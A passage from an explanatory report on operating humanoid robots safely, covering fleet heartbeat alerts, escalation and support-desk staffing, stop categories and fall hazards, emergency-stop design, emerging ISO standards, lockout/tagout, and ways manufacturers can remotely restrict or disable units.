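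Boston Dynamics also receives some fault data, which its product managers and engineers use to improve the product, not to send help. Its *Spot Privacy Notice* lists falls, collisions, detected faults and lost connections among the measurements sent to the company whenever the robot, its tablet or Orbit is online. Customers with the Enterprise version can switch these measurements off. Spot can also work without an internet connection, in which case the company doesn't receive the record of a fall until someone puts the tablet online.

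### Why silence must raise an alert

When a robot's heartbeat stops, the console should change the robot's status to "unknown" and alert someone. Otherwise, if a robot loses all power in a stairwell, the supervisor will see its last message, "Going to dock, 18 percent," for the rest of the shift. Bogle and Corpuz recommend explicit unknown states for this kind of system.

Waiting longer before sending an alert reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose 500 robots each send a heartbeat every five seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5.76 million heartbeats in total, and the network loses 1 percent of them, the limit UBTECH's manual sets on lost data packets for the Walker S2. An alert after two missed heartbeats in a row would produce almost 600 false alarms a day. Waiting for a third cuts that to about six and delays the alert by only five more seconds. But real losses come in clusters.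 A robot in a lift may miss every heartbeat until the doors open, so the console needs a longer limit for lifts and known dead spots.

A heartbeat can also continue after the important software has frozen, if a separate program sends it. *Heartbeat Watchdog*, part of the documentation for the drone-programming library MAVSDK, describes a remedy in which the heartbeat goes out only while the main application keeps confirming that it is running. On a humanoid, the program that monitors the joints could send this confirmation each time it completes a round of checks.

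The robot also has to detect lost contact, because it may be walking around with nobody watching. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a deployer set timed responses for when a program, such as the one on the tablet, stops checking in with Spot. In the documentation's example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, starts walking back along its route after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. When a Skydio drone loses its link, the pilot gets a visual alert and, according to Skydio's manual, the aircraft starts its return procedure.

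Walking back makes sense in a tunnel that people can't enter. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that it can also make things worse, because the robot would be moving unsupervised where the connection is bad. Spot's standard response is to sit down and power off. A care-home robot should also sit, but the complete shutdown at 60 seconds would be a mistake, because it would end the lights and the spoken warning and prevent the robot from reconnecting to report its location.

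### Who is told next

An escalation rule sets who gets the alert first, how long that person has to respond and who comes next. The care home in the invented example might use this one for an urgent fault in a robot that has already sat down:

| Time since the alert | Who is told | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Nurse on duty and manufacturer's support desk | Leg motors off, warning light on, spoken warning |
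| 3 minutes | Second carer | Repeats the warning when someone approaches |
| 6 minutes | Home's manager, by phone call | The same |
| 10 minutes | Anyone who answers the home's landline, called by the support desk | The same |
| Nobody answers | Support desk keeps calling and sends a technician | Stays seated and out of use until someone has inspected it |

How quickly an alert goes out should depend on the danger. If a battery cell is heating rapidly, the system should alert everyone on the contact list and the fire service at once. An alert about a knee joint that has run slightly warm for four evenings can wait until office hours.

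The escalation timer should stop only when a person accepts the alert. A delivery receipt shows that the phone is on, but not that anyone has seen the alert. Acceptance should also expire after perhaps ten minutes if nobody has reported back from the scene. The system should then restart the alert sequence, since the carer who accepted may have stopped to help a resident who had fallen.

No step in the table leaves the robot standing with its motors on while it waits for an answer. HMS Networks' *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from a maker of industrial network equipment, warns that safety messages may not arrive reliably in fleets of several hundred mobile machines, so each machine must be able to enter a safe mode by itself. The regulation, which applies from January 2027, also entitles a human supervisor to information from such machines. A robot that sits down can still be a hazard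 if it is in the way on a fire escape, and an alert about one there should go straight to someone who can move it.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a support desk looks after 500 robots, and each needs six minutes of help every four hours on average. That makes 125 requests an hour and 750 minutes of work, enough to keep 12.5 people busy. Requests don't arrive evenly, so a queue forms when several come at once, and a staff of thirteen would have almost no spare time to clear it.

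Call centres estimate the delay with the Erlang C formula:

average wait = C × s ÷ (n − a)

Here s is the average length of a job (six minutes), n is the number of people on duty, a is the number of people the work keeps busy (12.5), and C is the probability that everyone is busy when a request arrives. With thirteen people on duty, C is 0.85, and the wait is 0.85 × 6 ÷ 0.5, or about ten minutes.

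| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 89% | 2.4 minutes |
| 15 | 83% | 1 minute |
| 17 | 74% | 13 seconds |

Adding a fourteenth person cuts the wait by three quarters. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If requests took more similar amounts of time, waits would be shorter, but the pattern would be the same.

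False alarms could add enough work to overload the thirteen people. At the rate in the earlier example, 500 robots would produce about 80 false alarms in a 16-hour day. At ten minutes each, handling them would take another 0.8 of a person, raising the number needed to 13.3, so the queue would grow all day.

Control rooms have had this problem for decades. Dunn and Sands consider fewer than six alarms an hour per person very likely to be acceptable, about 12 the most a person can manage, and more than 30 very likely too many. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) also sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes, on the grounds that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover. Thirteen people sharing 125 requests an hour would get 9.6 each. The desk would need 21 people to keep to six each.

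The centre developed its targets for large process plants and advises other industries to adjust them, which a robot desk probably should. At six minutes each, 9.6 requests an hour take up 58 minutes, which leaves two minutes to write log entries and notice that three robots have the same fault.

Humanoid companies do not publish how often their robots need a person's help, so the best real comparison is with driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars per agent, close to the 38 robots per agent in the illustration. The agents advise the car's software rather than steer. If the whole fleet were on the road, 70 agents could give each car at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour, slightly less than the 1.5 minutes the illustration assumes. Outsiders cannot judge whether 70 agents are comfortably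 enough. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

Elsewhere, each person oversees far fewer machines. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), though it has since relaxed the rule. At Tau Robotics, where people steer the cleaning robots in real time, each working robot presumably needs its own operator. The ratio of machines to people is meaningful only if we know what kind of help the people provide.

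### When every robot needs help at once

The staffing formula assumes that robots have problems independently of one another, which isn't true when they share a network. If the mobile network that connects all 500 robots fails for twenty minutes, every robot sits down. A person must then check each robot's surroundings and restart it, which again takes six minutes per robot.

The silence alerts arrive within seconds of one another, about 38 for each of the thirteen people. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, more than ten alerts in ten minutes is a flood. Agility's engineers recommend software that groups related alerts, which would reduce these to a single line: "Connection lost, 500 robots, same mobile network."

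Grouping does nothing about the restarts, which come to 50 hours of work. Thirteen people can handle 130 robots an hour, so it looks as though they would finish in under four hours. But every robot that goes back to work starts to need ordinary help again. If B is the number of robots still waiting, the queue changes each hour by

(500 − B) ÷ 4 − 130

The first part is new requests from working robots, and the second is the work the desk completes. Half the fleet is running again after about 2 hours 40 minutes, but the queue takes about 13 hours to clear because ordinary requests take up nearly all of the desk's time by the end. Twenty people would clear it in about four hours. A faster restart would help even more. If each check took one minute and the thirteen people did the checks first, they would finish them in about 40 minutes, while ordinary requests waited.

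Something similar happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city, and more than 1,500 of the company's cars stalled, according to the county's transport agency, SFCTA (2026). The cars still had power, and they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, a car occasionally requests confirmation from a person before crossing. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road.

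Some of the stalled cars were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre. A desk that handles each request separately may clear a car to move while another still blocks it. The same would happen with six humanoids stalled in one warehouse aisle. The robot nearest the exit should go first, even if its request came last.

People on the street couldn't reach Waymo either. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes by a stalled car. Since July 2026, California law has required companies with driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds.

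Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems fair, although the design also contributed to the episode by allowing so many cars to request the same confirmation on the same evening. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle dark signals and introduced a system for handling the most serious problems first. It would not tell city legislators when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

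### Alerts that reach the wrong person, or nobody

If an alert goes only to the manufacturer, the person who receives it may understand the robot's knee but can't lead a resident away from the robot. The support desk may be in another country and may have only the phone number of the person who signed the contract. The desk needs a number at the site that someone will answer even at 19:40, and the deployer should test that number as often as it tests the fire alarm.

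In private homes, the alert often goes to an owner who isn't there. Suppose a woman buys a robot for her father and sets it up on her own phone. If it breaks down while she is on a plane, the alert goes to her and not to her father, who is sitting near the robot. The robot should alert him first, aloud. The app should also ask for a second contact during set-up, ideally a neighbour with a key, because a manufacturer that notices the fault may have nobody nearby to send.

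People usually have a good reason to mute an alarm. For example, a loose battery contact might send the same alert forty times in an evening, so the nurse silences it. Dunn and Sands call these repeated alerts chattering, and they recommend waiting before treating the problem as over. A 60-second delay turns a whole burst of alarms into one. They also recommend removing alarms that require no action and putting information worth knowing on a separate list. Plants that review their alarms this way often remove half of them.

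Where muting is still necessary, it should end automatically, for example at the end of the shift, and the manager should see a list of the alerts staff mute most. Each mute should apply to one fault on one robot, so that muting an alert about a loose contact doesn't also mute one about an overheating battery. It is harder to alert staff who have switched their phones to silent for a resident's sake. The best solution is probably the three-minute limit, after which a colleague gets the alert.

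Even when the alert works perfectly, the people on the escalation list can forget the person beside the robot, because they are dealing with a machine that is now safe. A resident who was talking to the robot has suddenly lost its company and may think they broke it. While its speech still works, the robot should explain that it has a fault, that the resident did nothing wrong, and who is coming and when. The message to staff should also include what the robot was doing when it stopped, so that they can finish the task, such as serving supper to the remaining residents. An alert about the resident's own health needs a separate route to someone qualified to respond.

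## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. It collapses when its power is cut, so anyone stopping one has to consider where it will land. Cutting the power makes most other machines safer, including factory robot arms, which have a fixed base and joint brakes that hold them roughly in place when the power goes off.

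Brakes alone can't guarantee that a robot will stay upright when its power is cut. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), published in September 2025 by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that a humanoid with every joint braked and switched off is not necessarily safe, because it may have locked into an unstable pose. UBTECH's *Walker S2 Product Manual* calls this state "wooden man" mode and says that the robot can stand but will fall over at a touch.

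### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop, which Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, summarises in *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on.

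On one of the company's own arms, a category 0 stop makes every joint brake as fast as it can, and the arm may stray from its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. That can matter to someone with a hand nearby, but the arm stays attached to its table. On a humanoid, the results are very different:

| Stop | Standing | Walking | Carrying a 15 kg box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: power off at once | Collapses, or stands stiffly until someone bumps into it if the joints have brakes | Falls, probably in the direction it was walking | Falls, and may drop the box first |
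| Category 1: controlled stop, then power off | Sits or kneels, then switches off | Finishes the step, brings its feet together, sits, then switches off | Puts the box down, sits, then switches off |
| Category 2: controlled stop, power on | Keeps its balance on the spot | Finishes the step and stands | Stands holding the box while its motors warm up |

A category 1 stop can cut power to an arm once the arm has stopped moving. A humanoid that has stopped moving but is still standing will fall as soon as its motors switch off, so the controlled part of the stop has to continue until the robot is sitting, kneeling or lying down.

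An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1 and must override every other function, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that restates the European version of the standard. Only a category 2 stop reliably keeps a humanoid upright where it is, but it can't serve as the emergency stop because the motors stay powered. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

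A load makes every stop harder. The Walker S2 weighs 70 kg and can carry 15 kg. If it holds that weight 40 cm in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 15 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 7 cm, which uses up much of the margin before the robot tips over its toes. Prather and Keller cite ISO guidance that loss of power should not make a robot arm drop its load. They note that a humanoid cannot follow that rule in the usual way because it may fall along with the load.

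A robot is hardest to stop safely when it is holding a person. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, which the existing standard for robots working beside people does not cover. If such a robot goes limp mid-lift, it drops the person and may land on top of them. If it freezes, the person is stuck in its arms, half out of bed. The least bad option is probably to lower the person back onto the mattress, which means the robot has to keep moving for several seconds after someone orders it to stop.

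### What a fall can do to someone

The energy a falling robot releases is roughly

E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the height of its centre of mass above the floor.

| Robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy | Equivalent to dropping a 20 kg sack from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 0.7 m | 240 J | 1.2 m |
| Full-size humanoid | 65 kg | 0.9 m | 574 J | 2.9 m |

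The larger robot has less than twice the mass but 2.4 times the energy, because its centre of mass also starts higher. The formula overstates both energies by a little over a tenth, since a fallen robot's centre of mass is still perhaps 10 cm above the floor. The larger robot is typical of current humanoids, which Prather and Keller say average 163 cm and 66 kg. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, a summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, puts the larger models at close to 200 pounds, or about 90 kg.

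How badly the robot injures someone depends on its energy, which part of the body it hits and the distance over which it slows down. If someone's body absorbed all 574 joules over 5 cm, the average force would be about 11,500 newtons, more than the weight of a tonne. Over 20 cm, it would be about 2,900 newtons. In a real fall, the floor and the robot's frame would absorb much of the energy, and a glancing blow would transfer very little. Padding reduces the force by giving the robot more distance to slow down in. Of the models Prather and Keller surveyed, only those made by 1X and Clone have no hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

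Researchers have derived force limits for contact between people and industrial robots, but only for single arms. Prather and Keller consider the equivalent limits for humanoids completely unknown. So nobody can yet say that 240 joules is acceptable and 574 is not, though either robot could badly hurt a child or a frail 85-year-old if it fell on them.

A toppling robot falls fast enough to leave people little time to get away. If a robot of average height topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where L is the robot's height, or about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). Someone pinned under a 66 kg robot needs other people to lift it off, because it can't get up without power. If its joints have locked, nobody can fold its limbs out of the way.

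Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But few humanoids work yet in homes or care homes, where the people nearby are least able to get out of the way.

Prather and Keller sketch a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction of travel. When someone enters the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground, stop stepping and adopt a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. They offer this as an illustration, not as a rule for a standard. UBTECH requires people to stay at least 1.5 m from a working Walker S2, but the robot is 1.76 m tall, so it could hit someone at that distance if it fell. iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks keeps 3 m away from full-size walking robots, according to *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*.

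### Freeze, sit, fall or go limp

Freezing is the simplest response to a problem. Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese safety standard for humanoids under which a robot that loses contact with its control system must freeze or slowly lower its arms instead of thrashing. Freezing works if both feet are on the ground, but a robot that freezes in mid-step will fall because it is on one foot with its weight moving forward.

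"Freeze" can also mean two different things. In the Walker S2's locked mode, every joint goes stiff and the robot topples if someone brushes against it. In its force-controlled standing mode, the robot also stays in place, but its motors keep correcting its balance, so it recovers from a push. The second mode is much safer in a corridor full of residents, but it needs a working battery, sensors and balance software, and a fault in at least one of these may be the reason for the stop.

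A seated robot no longer has that dependence. AgiBot's X2, a smaller humanoid, sits on command, and AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* specifies a stable stool or platform 35 to 40 cm high with support for the robot's back. Someone should still hold the handle on its back as the motors switch off. A suitable stool won't always be nearby, so a robot also needs a posture for an empty floor. Agility's Digit crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and lies in a fetal position when it powers off. Rocket Drew reported this for The Information in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, which the newsletter FutureParty quoted in December 2025.

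Sitting down also requires joints that may have failed. The care home's robot could lower itself onto the bench only because the motor in its overheating knee still worked and could bend the knee under the robot's weight. If the knee had seized, the robot would have needed another way down, perhaps leaning against a wall and sliding. A manufacturer should therefore test the sitting motion with each leg joint disabled in turn, as well as with all of them working.

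If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still influence where and how it lands. Fall predictors give between a few tenths of a second and just over a second of warning, which is enough for the robot to bend its knees and turn away from a person on one side. Prather and Keller suggest that a manufacturer could prove this ability by pushing the robot and checking whether it falls in the chosen direction. In a theme park, though, there may be people on every side, leaving no safe direction to fall.

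Switching the motors off is the final step of any shutdown, and AgiBot's guide describes how to do it with the X2 when there is no stool. The supervisor first puts the robot into a stiff standing mode while someone holds the handle on its back. AgiBot recommends that at least two people then lower it slowly to the ground. Once it is down, the supervisor presses the buttons for "zero torque", in which the motors produce no force. A safer variant in the guide adds a damping mode before zero torque, in which the joints resist movement, much as a door closer does, so the robot sinks instead of dropping.

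In an emergency, AgiBot tells the user to skip these steps and go straight to zero torque. There may therefore be nobody holding the robot, unlike in the routine procedure, where two people hold it, even though the robot is more likely to be upright and moving in an emergency.

The X2's emergency stop makes it go limp, whereas the one on UBTECH's Walker S2 locks every motor and stops the robot accepting outside commands. A limp robot can't crush a hand it was gripping, while a stiff one may stay upright long enough for people to step back. But a carer who has learned on one robot may do the wrong thing with the other, for example by letting go of an X2 that needs holding up. Anyone who runs both should label each emergency stop with what it makes the robot do.

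### How far a robot walks before a network stop works

Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 m/s and receives a heartbeat from the control system every 200 milliseconds. Its software treats three missed heartbeats in a row as a lost connection, then slows the robot evenly to a stop over half a second.

- Waiting for three heartbeats: 3 × 0.2 s × 1 m/s = 0.60 m
- Slowing down: ½ × 1 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.25 m
- Total: 0.85 m

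More than two thirds of the distance comes from waiting to confirm that the connection has failed. If an average robot then falls forwards at full length, it reaches another 1.63 m, so the danger extends about 2.5 m from where it was when the connection failed. Brooks's 3 m therefore seems less overcautious.

Stopping distance grows faster than speed. At 2 m/s, with the same rate of braking, the robot travels 2.2 m, of which 1.2 m is covered while waiting and 1 m while slowing down. Longer intervals between heartbeats increase the distance even more. With the five-second heartbeat from the earlier fleet console example, a robot walking at 1 m/s would cover 15 m during three missed messages. That interval is fine for telling a supervisor that a robot has stopped sending messages, but it is useless for stopping the robot before it reaches the stairs.

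A stop that a person orders over a good connection is no quicker. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the person takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive (the longest delay UBTECH allows on the Walker's network), the robot walks 1.4 m before it begins to slow down and stops after 1.65 m. This assumes that somebody is watching the robot, which is usually not the case at the support desk described above, where each person looks after 38 robots.

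A safety system on the robot itself avoids the network altogether. If it detects an obstacle and starts braking within 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in 0.35 m. A remote stop is still worth having, for instance to halt forty robots after a faulty software update, but the robot needs its own means of stopping for anything that is about to happen within a few metres of it. (Remote stops also give an attacker a way to make robots fall over.)

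Shortening the wait would cause more false stops, just as it causes more false alarms on a fleet console. With a limit of three missed heartbeats and the same 1 percent loss, the 500 robots in the earlier example would make about 140 unnecessary stops a day, because heartbeats would arrive 25 times as often. If each stop cut power to the motors, there would be about 140 falls a day.

The first response to a lost connection should be mild. The robot could stop stepping and stand with its balance control on, then carry on if the heartbeat returns within a few seconds. If the connection stays down, it could sit and then switch off its leg motors. The order matters more than the exact times because the robot must be able to balance until it is seated.

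### Buttons, radios and software that can fail

Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it without an app, a password or a network. A button on the body allows this, but to press it on a balancing robot, a person has to be within arm's reach, well inside the area the robot could fall into. The Walker S2's button is on its back, so a person pressing it is at least behind the robot, but the robot would cover the button if it were lying on its back. FutureParty reports that robot makers are debating whether an accessible button is the safest option.

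A wireless emergency stop lets someone stop the robot from a few metres away. Digit has one on its handheld controller, and the X2's controller also triggers its emergency stop. The device can send a "stop" message when someone presses the button, but a flat battery or a blocked signal would keep that message from reaching the robot. Alternatively, it can send a continuous "safe to run" signal that ends when someone presses the button, so that a flat battery or a blocked signal also stops the robot. The second design fails more safely but causes the false stops described above. Here too, the robot should stand still and then sit down if the signal is missing, and keep the more drastic response for a deliberate press.

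The handheld device also needs to show clearly whether it is connected and to which robot. A carer who grabs the controller for robot 6 while robot 7 is walking into a resident may take several seconds to realise the mistake. A carer can't make this mistake with a button on the robot's body, so a care home needs both the button and the handheld device.

The stop also has to work when the robot's AI software fails. If a vision program doesn't detect a child, for example, it won't trigger a stop. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* similarly says the underlying safety system should behave predictably even when the AI's perception fails. A framework called SPARK runs safety monitoring on controllers separate from the robot's main operating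 system, according to Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025). Factories have long used separate safety controllers for other machines.

On a robot arm, this separation can be very simple. The button opens a circuit, the motors lose power and the brakes engage, with no software involved. On a humanoid, a circuit can cut the power but can't make the robot sit down. Sitting down requires sensing, planning and balance control, which depend on much of the software that the stop circuit was meant to avoid.

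A timer is a reasonable compromise. When someone presses the button, a separate safety controller commands the robot to sit and starts the timer. It cuts the motor power as soon as the robot is down, or after perhaps three seconds if it is not. If the balance software fails, the robot falls, but it can't keep walking or swinging its arms past the time limit. Keeping the balance software separate from the AI that chooses the robot's actions also helps, because a failure in one then leaves the other running.

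This arrangement is hard to certify. The most important safety functions of industrial robots usually have to reach a level called PL d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Prather and Keller argue that a rate per hour is the wrong measure for balance, because whether a robot stays up depends on the floor, the load and whether someone has just bumped into it, and it can fall even when every component is working. They would instead measure how often the manoeuvre succeeds. Even the recovery controller that did well in the simulated tests on Digit failed to prevent about one fall in 33, a failure rate no safety engineer would accept in an emergency brake.

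### The thrashing robot in Beijing

In August 2026, a humanoid fell over on the exhibition floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Video shows it on its back, thrashing its arms and legs while several people try to hold it down, according to NDTV (2026). They do not manage to switch it off straight away. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese news site Cnwest that a visitor filmed the scene and that the stand's staff tried unsuccessfully to calm the robot.

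Many reports also give a lost connection to the remote control as the cause, but the evidence for this is thin. NDTV says the connection "reportedly" failed and embeds a social media post that uses the same word. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) states the remote failure in its headline, hedges it in the first paragraph, and later attributes it to unnamed reports. The Cnwest account, the closest of the three to the event, gives no cause. None of the three names or quotes the manufacturer.

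A lost connection can't be ruled out, but other faults would look much the same on video. The robot's legs could also kick if its balance controller kept sending commands to stand or step after the fall, or if the sensor that measures which way is up gave a bad reading. The footage doesn't show whether anyone pressed an emergency stop, whether one was within reach, or whether a button failed.

If the connection did fail, that would not fully explain what happened, because a robot that loses its remote control should become still, as the Chinese standard requires. Something on the robot itself must also have gone wrong, or its designers never gave it a proper response to a lost connection. Whatever the cause, the staff wrestled with a machine whose motors were still on and could have broken a finger.

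A better-documented fall happened two months later, on 22 October, at a Unitree event in Hangzhou. The company had unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid for security and rescue work, the day before. The robot failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had not commented when the report appeared three days later. Nobody had cut the power, so even a perfect emergency stop would not have prevented the fall. Anyone who approaches a robot broken like this may find sharp edges, exposed wiring, a damaged battery and motors that could still move.

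### The standards still being written

No published safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deals properly with robots that fall when they lose power. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial settings. An American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, could include legged machines, but according to Prather and Keller it covers tipping over only when the cause is a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base.

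In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part, on fitting such robots into a workplace, will follow.

Work on the ISO standard formally began in May 2025, and publication should come around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin calls three years fast for a standard, but manufacturers may ship tens of thousands more robots every year until then. Meanwhile, an American technical report, TR R15.108, examines the same problems, according to Sipes (2026) in *International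 Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. Sipes adds that until there is a standard, the businesses that use these robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

ISO 25785-1 does not cover many of the robots in this report. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover the care home's robot or AgiBot's theme-park robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator fully controls. Tau Robotics' cleaning robots in San Francisco are excluded both because they work in private homes and because people steer them.

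Those robots come under ISO 13482 instead. The current edition, from 2014, calls for designers to minimise the risk of the robot overturning or falling because of a failure or foreseeable misuse. For the details of stability it refers to wheelchair standards, although wheelchairs don't have to balance. The revision will cover service robots for personal and commercial use. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and its listing still showed the draft in the approval phase (stage 50.00) in June 2026.

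People involved in these standards disagree about how strict they should be, and The Information calls the disagreement over industrial humanoids a rift among roboticists. Novanta, which belongs to the group drafting ISO 25785-1, gives one side in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. It wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let each manufacturer choose how to achieve them. It worries that overly detailed rules would not keep up with advances in AI-driven control.

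Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, has the opposite worry about ISO 13482, the home-robot standard. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee objects that the standard's revision identifies hazards but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for those that arise between people and robots. Homes contain children, visitors, pets and clutter, and Lee argues that a robot safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms isn't really a home robot. Lee also points out that older adults, the likeliest users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

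Novanta is right that a standard shouldn't dictate a posture. A rule that every humanoid must sit would make no sense for one with a wheeled base, and kneeling may suit some designs better. But a standard that requires an outcome instead also needs a way to test it. Prather and Keller found no published test method for humanoid balance, so a manufacturer that promised a "safe fall" would have no agreed way to prove it, and buyers couldn't compare robots. The standard could require, for example, that a robot that loses power while walking lands within a stated distance in a stated share of trials, with pushes from every side, and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand certification, so contracts will probably repeat any vague requirements the committee writes now.

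### Why a stopped robot is not ready for repair

A robot that has stopped, sat down and switched off its leg motors is safe to walk past, but not yet safe to reach into. The US workplace rule on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147 (lockout/tagout), requires employers to make sure that a machine can't start or release stored energy while someone services it. The worker has to physically block the energy with a device such as a disconnect switch, and normally has to lock that device in position. Push buttons, selector switches and other parts of a control circuit don't count. A stop command sent over a network doesn't count either, because it also acts only through the control system and a restart could undo it.

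UBTECH's shutdown procedure for the Walker S2 meets most of the American rule's requirements. The technician puts the robot into damping mode, hangs it from a stand with its feet off the floor, switches off the joint motors, holds down the power button until the screen goes dark, and then turns off a separate power switch at the back. That last switch would satisfy the rule only if it physically breaks the circuit and the technician can lock it. Taking out the battery and locking the compartment, as the technician did in the care home, removes the need to rely on the switch.

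Gravity can still move a robot after its battery is disconnected. A raised arm will drop when its motor loses power, and a robot sitting on a bench can slide off when someone removes a part from its knee. The rule therefore also requires the technician to release or restrain stored energy, which for a humanoid means supporting the body and lowering or strapping the limbs. Before starting work, the technician has to verify that the isolation has worked, typically by trying to switch the robot on. The person who fitted the lock is normally the one who removes it, so a colleague can't unknowingly restore power while someone's fingers are still in the joint.

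The rule protects employees, so it doesn't cover a householder who opens up a robot. Support staff also can't comply with it remotely, because the robot sends nothing once the battery is out, and an engineer at the console can't tell this from a lost Wi-Fi connection.

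## Disabling a unit remotely and putting it back in service

A manufacturer or deployer can disable a robot in several ways, from slowing it down to leaving it unable to do anything.

### From a speed limit to the loss of the cloud

The details vary between models, but the main measures, from mildest to most severe, usually work like this:

| Measure | What still works | Can the user reverse it? | Does it affect a robot that is offline? |
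|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or zone limit | Everything, but more slowly or in fewer rooms | Often, if the deployer set it | Only if the robot received it earlier |
| Removal of one function | All other functions | Rarely | Only if the robot received it earlier |
| Motion lock | Speech, lights, charging and alerts | No | Only if the robot received it earlier |
| Account suspension | Buttons on the robot and perhaps its handheld controller, but not the app | Only by appealing to the company | The user can't log in, but the robot may carry on |
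| Expired licence | Anything the licence doesn't cover | By renewing it, if the company agrees | Yes, if the robot checks the date itself |
| Disabling update | Whatever the new software allows, possibly nothing | Only by installing other software | Only if the robot received it earlier |
| Withdrawal of the cloud service | Whatever runs on the robot itself | Only with a replacement server | No, since it is already working without the cloud |

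A speed limit suits a fault that matters only when the robot is under heavy load. If the care home's support desk had noticed the warm knee on the second evening, it could have halved the robot's walking speed and let it keep serving supper until a technician came.

Removing one function is also a fairly mild measure. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, developers need a particular licence installed on the four-legged Spot to control its joints directly. Without the licence, the robot can still walk. Unitree disables some advanced movements on the G1 AIR, a consumer version of its humanoid. Determined users can sometimes undo such restrictions. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk hosted by the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, describes how researchers reverse-engineered the robot's software and unlocked the movements.

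Suspending an account locks the user out but doesn't necessarily disable the robot. UBTECH's *Terms of use* (2018) let the company freeze or permanently disable the account of a user who seriously or repeatedly breaks its rules. If the company considers a notice appropriate, the user gets it the next time they open the account. This could be dangerous with a walking robot, because the owner might discover the suspension while trying to stop the robot through the app.

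With an expiring licence, the company can disable a robot without sending it a command. The robot has to renew the licence over the network from time to time, and the company refuses the next renewal. How quickly this works depends on how long each licence lasts. If a robot renews a 30-day licence every day, it may keep working for up to 30 days after the company decides to disable it. If it renews a one-hour licence every ten minutes, it stops within the hour, but an hour-long internet outage would also stop every working robot in the building. In either case, the robot should check its licence while it is docked and about to start a job, so that it doesn't stop halfway across a room.

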